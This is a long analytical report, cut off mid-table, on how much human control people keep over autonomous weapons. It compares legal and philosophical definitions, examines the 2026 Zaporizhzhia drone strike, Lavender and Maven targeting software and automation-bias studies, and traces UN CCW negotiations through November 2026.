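Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before soldiers get them. These officials check, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area that commanders and operators intended, and that it will otherwise stop or ask an operator for further input. Testers have to try it against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, which is more demanding than anything in the ICRC's list. Operator-supervised guns like the Phalanx can skip the senior review if they defend ships or bases and fire only at objects such as missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

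Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive never makes clear what an "appropriate" level of judgment is or who decides. The second objection is only partly fair, because the senior officials must verify that each weapon they review allows an appropriate level. The first is right, because the limits on time and area follow the commander's intentions, regardless of what the commander knows about the place. If a commander intends a drone to hunt for a month without radio contact, that is consistent with the directive's wording, and only the reviewers' good sense or the law of war would rule it out.

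The directive also gives little guidance on the program that lists buildings. A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if software finds possible targets and ranks those an operator has selected, as long as an operator makes the final selection. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that directs other weapons, if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would cover a program that by itself sends drones to attack, but might not cover one that waits for an officer's click, although CSIS also argues for including any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill".

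### Control as responding to reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, ask instead what makes an action someone's own. They borrow an answer from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control what they do if the process that leads to the action is their own and responds to reasons. A man walking to the station to catch a train would stop if he learned that the train was cancelled, while someone sleepwalking there would carry on.

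Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to machines with two conditions. One, which they call "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The test is to change the facts and see whether the machine's behaviour changes as those reasons require. The officer has a reason to destroy a launcher that is about to fire. That reason disappears if the crew raises a white flag, so a drone that attacks anyway fails the tracking condition.

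The other condition is "tracing." The system's actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. This person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them responsible. Even an army with excellent staff could fail this condition. If only the engineers understand the software and only the officer understands the battlefield, nobody may be in a position to foresee that the drone will mistake irrigation pipes for rocket tubes.

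This account explains why having a person decide each shot is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. The officer who approves 200 buildings has the final say over every strike, but may lack control if those approvals hardly respond to reasons. The captain of the warship has control without choosing when the gun fires, because the gun does what the captain has reason to want in a wide range of situations and the captain knows its limits.

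It is hard to decide which reasons count. The commander wants to destroy launchers, the law protects the farmer, and the engineer may have cared mostly about passing the acceptance test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven refer to the relevant moral reasons, so anyone applying their test must first settle what is morally relevant. They also set no threshold for how many situations a weapon must handle correctly, though no drone will respond to every reason a conscientious pilot might notice, and tired pilots miss some too. The theory is good at diagnosing a lack of control, but a procurement officer could not put it into a contract without adding a list of situations and a pass mark.

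### The wording in the UN draft

UN negotiators have produced something closer to such a list. In a draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the Group of Governmental Experts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and set out how states should ensure it:

- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- The people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of attacks.
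- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during use.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter, and armies use it only against military objects.

Much of this resembles the ICRC's limits, but the wording is looser. States "should" take these measures, and the "and/or" allows a timer instead of an off switch. Taken literally, the restriction to military objects would rule out people as targets, as the ICRC wants, but this is also only something states "should" do.

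The draft covers only weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. An earlier version, from July 2024, also included weapons that need "only nominal human input" after activation. Article 36 supported that wording as a way to close loopholes, but the December 2025 draft omits it. Without it, an army could argue that a weapon falls outside the rules because a soldier taps "yes" before each shot.

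The group's final report, which it adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026 after a fight over the wording, uses "control and human judgment" instead. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked for the word "human" to apply to both nouns. In a United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate accepts the new order because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. The phrase's requirements are still unsettled. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate denies that it requires constant direct control in every phase of use. None of the main accounts requires that either, so Turkey's reading weakens the phrase less than it may seem to.

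### The map from Gill's years as chair

The work Gill oversaw in Geneva is the best clue to what he means by human control. His summary of the 2018 discussions included a grid of the phrases that delegations preferred. Each phrase combined a verb such as "maintaining" or "ensuring", an adjective such as "meaningful" or "appropriate", and a noun such as "supervision", "control" or "judgment". Gill left the choice of phrase open and moved the discussion to the points at which people act on a weapon, which delegates could describe without first agreeing on a phrase.

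The group's 2018 report lists these points in order: political direction before development begins; research and development; testing, evaluation and certification; deployment, training, and command and control; "use and abort"; and assessment after use. Delegates called the chair's diagram of these stages the "sunrise slide" because of its shape.

Most of the human control over the launcher-hunting drone comes before take-off, much of it from people who never see the battlefield. A government first decides whether it wants such a weapon. Engineers then set how close a match must be before the drone strikes, testers measure the error rate of one in 200, and the officer chooses the farmland and the two hours. Someone may be able to call the drone back. Afterwards, investigators compare what it hit with what it should have hit, and the engineers can correct the software.

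The same report contained ten possible guiding principles. The group added another, on the interaction between humans and machines, in 2019 under Gill's successor, Ljupčo Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, and the treaty's members endorsed all eleven that November. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to machines. Armies must operate the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". States must review whether new weapons are legal, and should consider the risk that hackers or terrorists will get hold of them. Policymakers should not describe the technology as if it were human. Under the principle added in 2019, interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and its quality and extent depend on the weapon and the circumstances.

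None of the eleven principles requires a person to approve each attack, and "control" appears only as part of "command and control". This suggests that by human control Gill means control throughout a weapon's life, with a person answerable at each stage. His remark to Kommersant that companies answer for unsafe products and commanders for their own actions fits this reading well. If it is right, he could accept a weapon that selects its own targets. But as chair, Gill was recording what every delegation could agree to, and he may privately want more.

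As a test of human control, the map lacks a minimum standard, so an army could name a responsible person at every stage and still release a drone that nobody properly understands.

### Six verdicts on one drone

Suppose the officer sends the drone on its two-hour search of the farmland while the farmer is out in his lorry. The drone carries one warhead and destroys itself if it finds no target. Enemy jamming cuts its radio link after take-off. The officer knows the error rate from the test report.

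| Test | What decides the case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of involvement | Nobody can approve or veto the strike | Out of the loop, so it fails any rule that demands a veto |
| ICRC limits | The target type is suitable and the search is short, but civilians are nearby and nobody can intervene | Probably fails |
| Department of Defense directive | The drone keeps to the time and area that the commander intended | Passes if senior officials approve it |
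| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The officer understands the drone, but it cannot respond to a white flag or to a farmer beside the launcher | Fails on tracking |
| GGE on LAWS draft of 2025 | It has a perimeter, a time limit and a self-destruct mechanism | Probably passes |
| Gill's 2018 map | People act at every stage up to launch, but cannot abort | No verdict |

The UN draft is similar to the ICRC's limits, but unlike them it accepts self-destruction in place of an off switch. A self-destruct timer ends the danger to the farmer after two hours, whereas an operator with a working link could save him in the first ten minutes.

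Restoring the link would meet the ICRC's demand for supervision and put a human on the loop. It would satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven only if someone watched the video closely enough to notice a white flag and had time to act on it. Moving the search to an uninhabited desert would also help, because with no farmer to respond to, a much cruder drone could still do what its commander has reason to want, except when a crew surrenders.

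The ICRC's approach seems the most useful of these for an officer who has to decide today, because the officer can check the target type, area and duration before launch. But it would not help the officer with 200 buildings to approve, because the ICRC wrote its limits for weapons that strike without human intervention. The American directive does not treat a weapon as autonomous if an operator selects each target, and the UN draft does not cover this case either. Only the tests for meaningful control apply here, and whether there is meaningful control depends on what the officer does with those two and a half minutes.

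## Do people keep control of such weapons in practice?

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit an apartment building near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people below: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Seven weeks later, The New York Times reported that, according to Ukrainian investigators, no human had picked the drone's final target. The drone seems to have worked much like the imaginary launcher-hunting drone in the previous sections, with people choosing a place and a type of object and leaving the rest to software.

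### What investigators found in Zaporizhzhia

The drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing model. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, according to *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), a summary of the Times report by the independent Russian news site Meduza. Molniyas that struck the city carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Inside them, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small robotics computer that the American chip maker Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Its contents were unencrypted, so experts could view the stored terrain images and read the code that showed what kinds of objects the drone was meant to attack.

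From this they worked out how the drone probably flies. An operator programs a course to a particular petrol station. On the way, the drone compares its camera images with the stored images to stay on course. Near the station, its software looks for objects it was trained to recognize, such as propane tanks, picks one and steers the drone into it.

The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody steered the drone in flight, since it could not have received commands. They are much weaker evidence of how it chose a target, because a drone could also fly to fixed coordinates without a radio link, as many missiles do. The claim that software made the final choice depends on the code, which experts on one side of the war have read and described. Ukrainian officials showed the Times reporters two other drones that were largely intact, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians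 does not appear in the article. Nvidia confirmed that the reporters' photographs showed its module. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the company denies selling such modules in Russia and says it cannot track what resellers do with them.

The drone failed to clear the apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded, according to *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* (Tom's Hardware). The software did not mistake Bubynets for a propane tank. A pilot watching live video might have flown around the building, or might have hit it too. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets is likely a war crime, but people made that decision before take-off. The strike is therefore better evidence that nobody could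 correct the drone in flight than that a machine chose to attack civilians.

Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the Times that "machines are making decisions to strike". Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, wants a ban on autonomous weapons, but in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) he doubts that the drone was fully autonomous, because people had chosen the petrol station, the type of target and the moment of launch. He points out that Israel's Harpy has long been able to find radars by itself. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS calls the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians.

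Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon depends on how specific the operators' choice of target was. Under the American directive, the tanks at one petrol station might count as a specific group that an operator had selected, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. If it would also have attacked a propane tank in a garden after straying off course, the operators had selected only a type of object, and the drone was autonomous. The distinction made no difference to the people on the ground, because nobody could call the drone back.

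Anna Nadibaidze, who studies international politics at the University of Southern Denmark, thinks the "killer robot" label misses what matters about the strike. In the podcast episode accompanying Meduza's *Forget 'The Terminator'* (2026), she says Russia lags behind Ukraine in this field but is just as dangerous. She warns against taking Russian military journals and state media at face value, and describes how Russian weapons developers get Western chips and chatbots despite sanctions. In August, Ukrainian intelligence had found the same Nvidia module in a new Russian cruise missile, according to The Insider. The modules support Oreshkin's admission in Moscow that Russia lags in microelectronics. They also suggest that a country need not lead in AI to build a weapon that nobody can call back.

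### Why jamming pushes drones towards autonomy

An ordinary attack drone depends on two radio links, one that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and another that carries video back. Defenders try to break the command link by placing a jammer near the likely target and transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the pilot is ten kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 500 metres from it, the noise reaches the drone 400 times more strongly than the commands do. At 100 metres, the noise is 10,000 times stronger. Hills and buildings also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. So pilots tend to lose control in the last stretch of flight, when a small steering error can make the drone miss.

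One remedy is to automate only the steering. A person still chooses the target, because the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the video still works, and the software follows that vehicle after the link fails. According to Meduza's account of the Zaporizhzhia strike, the two armies had used machine vision at scale only in this way until then.

Defenders can respond by using stronger jammers or placing them further forward, so that the link fails before the pilot sees anything worth attacking. The pilot then can't mark a target, so the drone has to search by itself for a type of object that someone specified before launch. If jamming also blocks satellite navigation, the drone needs stored pictures of the ground to find its way. The radio is now of little use in the attack, and transmitting makes the drone easier to detect. Engineers therefore have good reason to leave the radio out,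 although doing so removes the last chance to call off the strike.

Each of these steps solves a practical problem left by the previous one, and none requires a general to decide that machines should choose whom to kill. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026) describes the result in eastern Ukraine, where electronic warfare is cutting the links between operators and their machines. Sparrow gives the same reason for Ukrainian drones that chase a target after a person has designated it. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that its forces are also testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. As of late August, Meduza knew of no deaths from those tests. Ukraine says Russia has been testing its own such systems in Zaporizhzhia since May.

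Both armies have also flown drones that a pilot can control until impact despite jamming, because the signal travels through a fibre-optic cable that unreels behind the drone. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag. Even if every link worked perfectly, armies would have a second incentive to give up human control, because an army that needs a pilot for each drone can fly only as many at once as it has pilots. *The future of combat* predicts that removing this limit will let armies use far larger numbers of cheap munitions, and eventually swarms. A commander who launches 500 drones at once may not want 500 people to choose their targets.

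### Officers and the lists they approve

Decision-support software leaves the final decision to a person, so human control depends on how that person makes it. The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group and marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The army had reportedly tested a sample and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time.

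The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officer's figure applied to everyone on the list, one person could have approved all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. With one name in ten wrong, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake, and checking their sex would not have identified the men among them as errors. But based on later press coverage, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, consider the early reports that each decision took seconds "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before an attack.

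That correction moves the problem to an earlier stage, when commanders set the score at which a person counts as a militant. If they lower it, the list gets longer and the added names are less certain, so the share of mistakes rises before any officer reads an entry. An officer who spends ten minutes on each name may still approve many wrong ones, because the army's rules allow weaker evidence. The public argument has mostly been about the 20-second reviews, but the threshold probably determined the fate of more people.

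Since then the United States has used such software on a larger scale. Its Maven Smart System combines images and other data to identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American army corps using Maven before 2026 needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Moffett puts its output at more than 1,000 targets a day, or one every 86 seconds. Many officers can work in parallel, so this rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target. But if an army also uses the software to reduce staff, it will have fewer people to question a growing number of targets.

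In the opening hours of that war, on 28 February 2026, a strike on a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 156 people, most of them children. An American inquiry found that targeting data still listed the school as part of a neighbouring military compound, although the two had been separate for years. Officials blamed the outdated data, not the technology. A UN fact-finding mission found that the strike was likely a war crime because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

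Moffett uses the strike to show that AI-assisted targeting is only as good as its data. He does not establish that Maven proposed the school, and armies made such mistakes long before they had this software. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, an error the US government blamed partly on outdated maps. Still, the officials' distinction between data and technology matters little to an officer at a screen. If the file wrongly lists a site as a military compound, a program will pass that error on faster, and the officer can find it only by checking the site again. With 1,000 targets a day, officers cannot recheck them all, so someone has to choose which ones to check.

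### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it. Either can weaken human control, because an officer may approve whatever the program suggests or ignore its correct warning that a target is civilian.

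The largest relevant experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify aircraft, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. They could then change their answers, so the researchers could see who switched and on whose advice.

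People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a subject superficially overestimate their understanding. If the pattern holds in armies, a short introductory course on AI could make soldiers worse at supervising it. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

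Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to misplaced trust or distrust in the algorithm and followed its advice more appropriately. This encouraging result contradicts the fear that military discipline makes people obey machines.

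The comparison has weaknesses. The cadets volunteered for a tiny bonus on their course grade, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. They all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The public also answered at least 22 months earlier, when far fewer people regularly used chatbots, so the timing may explain part of the difference. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot definitively prove that military training is responsible.

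Neither experiment closely resembles combat. Identifying an aircraft with a decision aid is a realistic task for fairly junior personnel, as Horowitz and Kahn argue. But the cadets took a median of 12 minutes over the whole survey, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. The officer in the previous section has to judge 200 buildings in an eight-hour shift, perhaps after several such shifts, with superiors waiting for targets. The studies measure people's initial inclination to trust a machine much better than they measure how that inclination changes after the machine has been right for a month.

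In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An officer who has checked 300 correct recommendations has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. So an army that improves its software may also weaken the human check on it, and it should not assume that the officer will stay as reliable as before.

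Real accidents show both errors, though with no control group. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures in units that normally defaulted to the automated settings. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified an airliner, but the crew, who had the final say, rejected its output under extreme stress.

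### When both sides automate

Lavender and Maven speed up one army's decisions against a much weaker opponent. If both armies have such systems, machines may decide faster than people can assess the consequences, so a clash could escalate beyond anyone's control, according to RBC's *Economist предупредил о риске войн, которые люди не успеют остановить* (2026), a Russian summary of The Economist's December article.

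Suppose two armies patrol a disputed border with drones programmed to fire back within two seconds. One drone mistakes a flash of sunlight for a missile launch and shoots. The other side's drone returns fire, more drones join in, and the two sides could exchange 30 shots within a minute. A commander who needs five minutes to find out what happened would have an explanation only after 150 shots, when there are already real losses to avenge. Each drone may have followed its instructions correctly after the initial mistake, and each army's records would show that it responded to an attack.

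Stock markets have had a similar problem. In May 2010 automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes, and they began to recover after an exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. Opposing armies have no neutral body that can pause a battle. They could agree on something similar in advance, such as a hotline and a rule that drones near the border hold their fire, but each would have to trust the other to comply.

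Evidence about this danger comes mostly from war games. In one that RAND, an American research organization, published in 2020, human players ran forces with autonomous systems in a crisis in East Asia, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. A few sessions with invented rules can show how this could happen, but not how likely it is. Real experience is somewhat reassuring. Warships have had automatic guns against missiles for decades, and these have not started a war, probably because they fire only at things about to hit the ship. The risk grows when an automatic response can reach the other side's territory or crews.

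A serious scare in 2026 unfolded slowly enough for people to catch the error. During the war with Iran that spring, a report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) adds that an analyst had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest and that the chatbot misidentified the cargo. Armed personnel prepared to board, and military planes were in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the operation and discovered how the analyst had produced it, according to the CNN text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One source told CNN that the report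 had "almost started a war".

Human control did stop the operation, but late, and apparently nothing warned the intelligence report's readers that a chatbot had contributed to it. Automation bias normally affects people who know that their advice comes from a machine. The officials who planned the boarding seem to have thought they were reading a colleague's work, so no training in AI would have told them to distrust it. Requiring intelligence reports to disclose any use of AI would take little effort. The rule would be harder to enforce in a department that wants to give AI to three million people and where, according to officials cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, different offices use different tools under different safety standards. If both forces had been automated, officials would not have had the hours in which they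 found this mistake.

### Could autonomy spare civilians?

People who favour more autonomy can draw on much of the same evidence. The crew of the *Vincennes* killed 290 people by overruling a machine, and an outdated file that no human corrected led to the deaths in Minab. Soldiers get tired and frightened, and some take revenge. A drone has no life to protect, so its designers can make it wait for a clearer view where a soldier would shoot first to survive. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that, for this reason, machines could behave better than soldiers. When investigators find a fault, engineers can correct it in every drone at once, whereas an army has to train each new recruit.

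Supporters can also argue that an autonomous drone should be compared with the weapon an army would otherwise use. Critics tend to compare it with a careful pilot who has a perfect video link, but that option isn't available under heavy jamming. The army may instead fire unguided rockets, which carry much larger warheads and can land a hundred metres or more from where the crew aimed them. If a drone with a small charge can find and destroy only the launcher in the farmer's field, a ban could mean that a salvo of rockets hits both the field and the farmhouse. Software could also protect people more directly. A program that compared old target files with recent aerial pictures might have detected a playground in Minab.

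This is a serious argument, and a critic who cares about civilians cannot answer it by saying that machines lack compassion. But it depends on armies using the technology in this way. A program can steer very accurately to the wrong building, so accuracy in hitting targets does not show accuracy in choosing them. Software errors are also less independent than soldiers' errors. If one soldier mistakes irrigation pipes for rocket tubes, the next may not, but a thousand drones with the same program will probably all make the same mistake until someone notices.

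The number of attacks matters as well. If software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, from 2 per cent to 1, but also lets an army attack 1,000 targets a day instead of 100, the number of wrong strikes rises from two a day to ten. The army could still truthfully report that each strike is half as likely to hit the wrong target. A faster campaign might save lives overall by ending sooner, as supporters could argue, but better aim is not evidence that it would.

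In *Beyond Belief*, an essay for the US Army War College, Hill and Gerras (2024) defend autonomy on grounds other than sparing civilians. They argue that moral objections should not limit the development of AI that makes lethal decisions, because such objections have a dismal record of stopping terrible weapons. They think people do better at governing a military technology after it has spread. The early ban on blinding lasers is a counterexample. But Hill and Gerras are right that "we should not do it" is a different claim from "we cannot do it", and critics who predict that military AI will never work well rest their case on a forecast that may soon prove wrong.

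Armies could test whether autonomy spares civilians by comparing autonomous attacks with attacks by the weapons they would otherwise have used, against the same kinds of target, in similar places and under similar jamming. They would have to count the civilians harmed for each military target destroyed, and include the drones that missed or crashed, since the one in Zaporizhzhia killed people without reaching its target. Investigators independent of the army would need access to the strike sites, because an army that relies on the drone's own video may count every person near a launcher as a fighter. To detect a fall in wrong strikes from 2 per cent to 1 with reasonable confidence, researchers would need about 2,300 strikes of each kind. The United States attacked thousands of targets in Iran, so a sample of that size is possible, but no army is known to have published such a comparison.

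Decision-support software would be easier to test, and the tests would not require firing at anyone. During an exercise, organizers could plant known errors among the program's recommendations, such as a school that an old file lists as a barracks, and count how many the officers approve in the first hour of a shift and in the eighth. They could repeat the test at 50 recommendations a day and at 500, and with officers who have used the program for a week or for a year. An army could publish the share of planted errors its officers caught without revealing how its software finds real targets.

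## What have governments agreed about autonomous weapons?

Governments have not agreed on any binding rules specifically for autonomous weapons. More than twelve years of talks have produced eleven guiding principles that grew out of Gill's work in Geneva, a report on what a future agreement could contain, and a decision on 21 November 2026 to write some kind of "instrument" within two years. Armies can legally disregard all of these, but they must still obey the older rules these documents refer to.

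Around 100 of the CCW's 128 member states wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026). But the members decide by consensus, so a single formal objection blocks a proposal. Silence counts as agreement, so a government can accept a text it dislikes without having to vote for it. Under a two-thirds rule, 86 states would be enough, and the members would probably be negotiating a treaty now.

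Consensus is useful because rules on autonomous weapons matter most in the armies building the weapons, and those armies are more likely to follow a rule their own governments accepted. But a government can demand concessions for years and still refuse to join at the end.

### From questions to an "instrument"

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that the members first asked for an informal meeting of experts "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this field. They held these meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. According to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, the subject felt closer to science fiction than to military reality at the time, and delegates spent much of their time on definitions. The Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017, with Gill as chair.

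The treaty's review conference in December 2021 did not order the negotiations that campaigners had hoped for. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) listed the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents. The members instead told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they changed the task to formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Diplomats use "instrument" for anything from a treaty to a set of voluntary guidelines, and the phrase "without prejudging its nature" kept both possibilities open.

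This was the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The members gave the group ten meeting days a year and wanted the work done by the end of 2025 if possible. The new chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as delegations commented. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a November 2024 version, partial revisions in March 2025, a full revision in May and further changes to one part in September.

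Debate over the word "lethal" could take up much of this time. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few states that insisted on keeping it in the description of the weapons, since the group's mandate and title include it. With that word in place, a government could argue that the drone from the earlier sections is not a lethal weapon system because it targets rocket launchers, not people, even though a launcher has a crew and a farmer may be standing next to it.

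Even so, support for the draft text grew. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

### Four votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes indicate what governments would do if none had a veto. Since 2023, its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted every autumn on a resolution about autonomous weapons.

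| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | That the CCW finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

The number of states supporting the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons has hardly changed, even though the resolutions now ask for much more. That is a better sign for a treaty than a growing majority for a vague text would be. Stop Killer Robots (2025) treated the third resolution mainly as pressure on the Geneva talks. It could do no more than that, because the Assembly has no authority over the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which the talks are held.

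The opposition has changed more than the majority. Russia voted no every time. In 2023 one opponent, apparently Russia, complained that the resolution would undermine the expert group, "the only and best forum" for the subject, according to an official UN record. India also voted no that year, and the United States voted yes. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that by 29 October 2026 the five opponents were Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but anyone can check the votes.

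In 2023, Secretary-General Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for concluding negotiations on a binding treaty. He and the president of the ICRC jointly appealed for one in October 2023, and Guterres and the Red Cross repeated the appeal in August 2026, shortly before the expert group's final session. The ICRC (2026) followed on 28 August with a working paper on what the treaty should contain. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes 2026 as Guterres's deadline for launching negotiations. Governments missed both deadlines, and Guterres leaves office at the end of the year.

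### The cuts in September

In early September 2026 the expert group had to agree on a final report. Delegates had been discussing drafts for almost two years, but much of the dispute took place in one closed session. On 26 September The Washington Post, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, reported that American and Russian diplomats had spent roughly 15 hours removing safeguards from the draft.

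*U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), a summary by the Ukrainian news site NV, reports that the deleted passages would have required weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and users to take ethical considerations into account. Another deleted passage would have required humans to verify military targets identified by AI before a strike. The Americans and Russians each brought about ten lawyers, making their delegations nearly twice the size of others, and smaller teams could hardly follow the changes.

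The two countries left the general phrase about human control in the report, though in a weaker word order, but the report lost several passages that would have explained what it requires. An officer can do little with the phrase alone, but can act on a requirement that a drone behave predictably, for example by refusing to launch one that nobody has tested in fog.

The deletion of human verification is the most alarming of these changes and also the easiest to defend. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said it could mean that machines "make life‑and‑death decisions without human control". But requiring a person to verify every target before a strike would ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Read strictly, the deleted clause would also stop a warship's automatic gun from firing at a missile ten seconds away. A government that had not agreed to such a ban had good reason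 to object, though it could have proposed an exception for missile defence instead. The duty in Additional Protocol I to do everything feasible to verify targets remains in force despite the deletion.

The objection to "reliable" is harder to understand. The Pentagon adopted reliability as one of its five ethical principles for AI in 2020, so the American lawyers probably worried less about the idea than about who would interpret it. Neither the State Department nor Russia's foreign ministry answered the Post's questions. The named critics in its story all want a treaty, and its three unnamed sources may too. But the story's main claim fits what happened two months later, when more people described the bargaining.

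A UN transcript shows that an official presiding over preparations for the November conference congratulated Robert in den Bosch because the group had "successfully reached consensus on a set of elements". The group had indeed reached consensus, as its mandate asked, and treaty supporters could now point to elements that Russia and the United States had accepted.

### The night of 20 November

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama tried to build on those elements. They proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol, a binding addition to the CCW, by the end of that year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee at the review conference, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028.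 His plan would have given negotiators 30 days, as many as the expert group had just spent on the elements.

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Its objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes Russia using the same method in November 2024, when it refused to confirm the rules for the annual meeting without restrictions on observers. When delegates meet informally, campaigners and journalists find it harder to see who demanded which change.

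In Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the successive proposals read almost like a record of a retreat:

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
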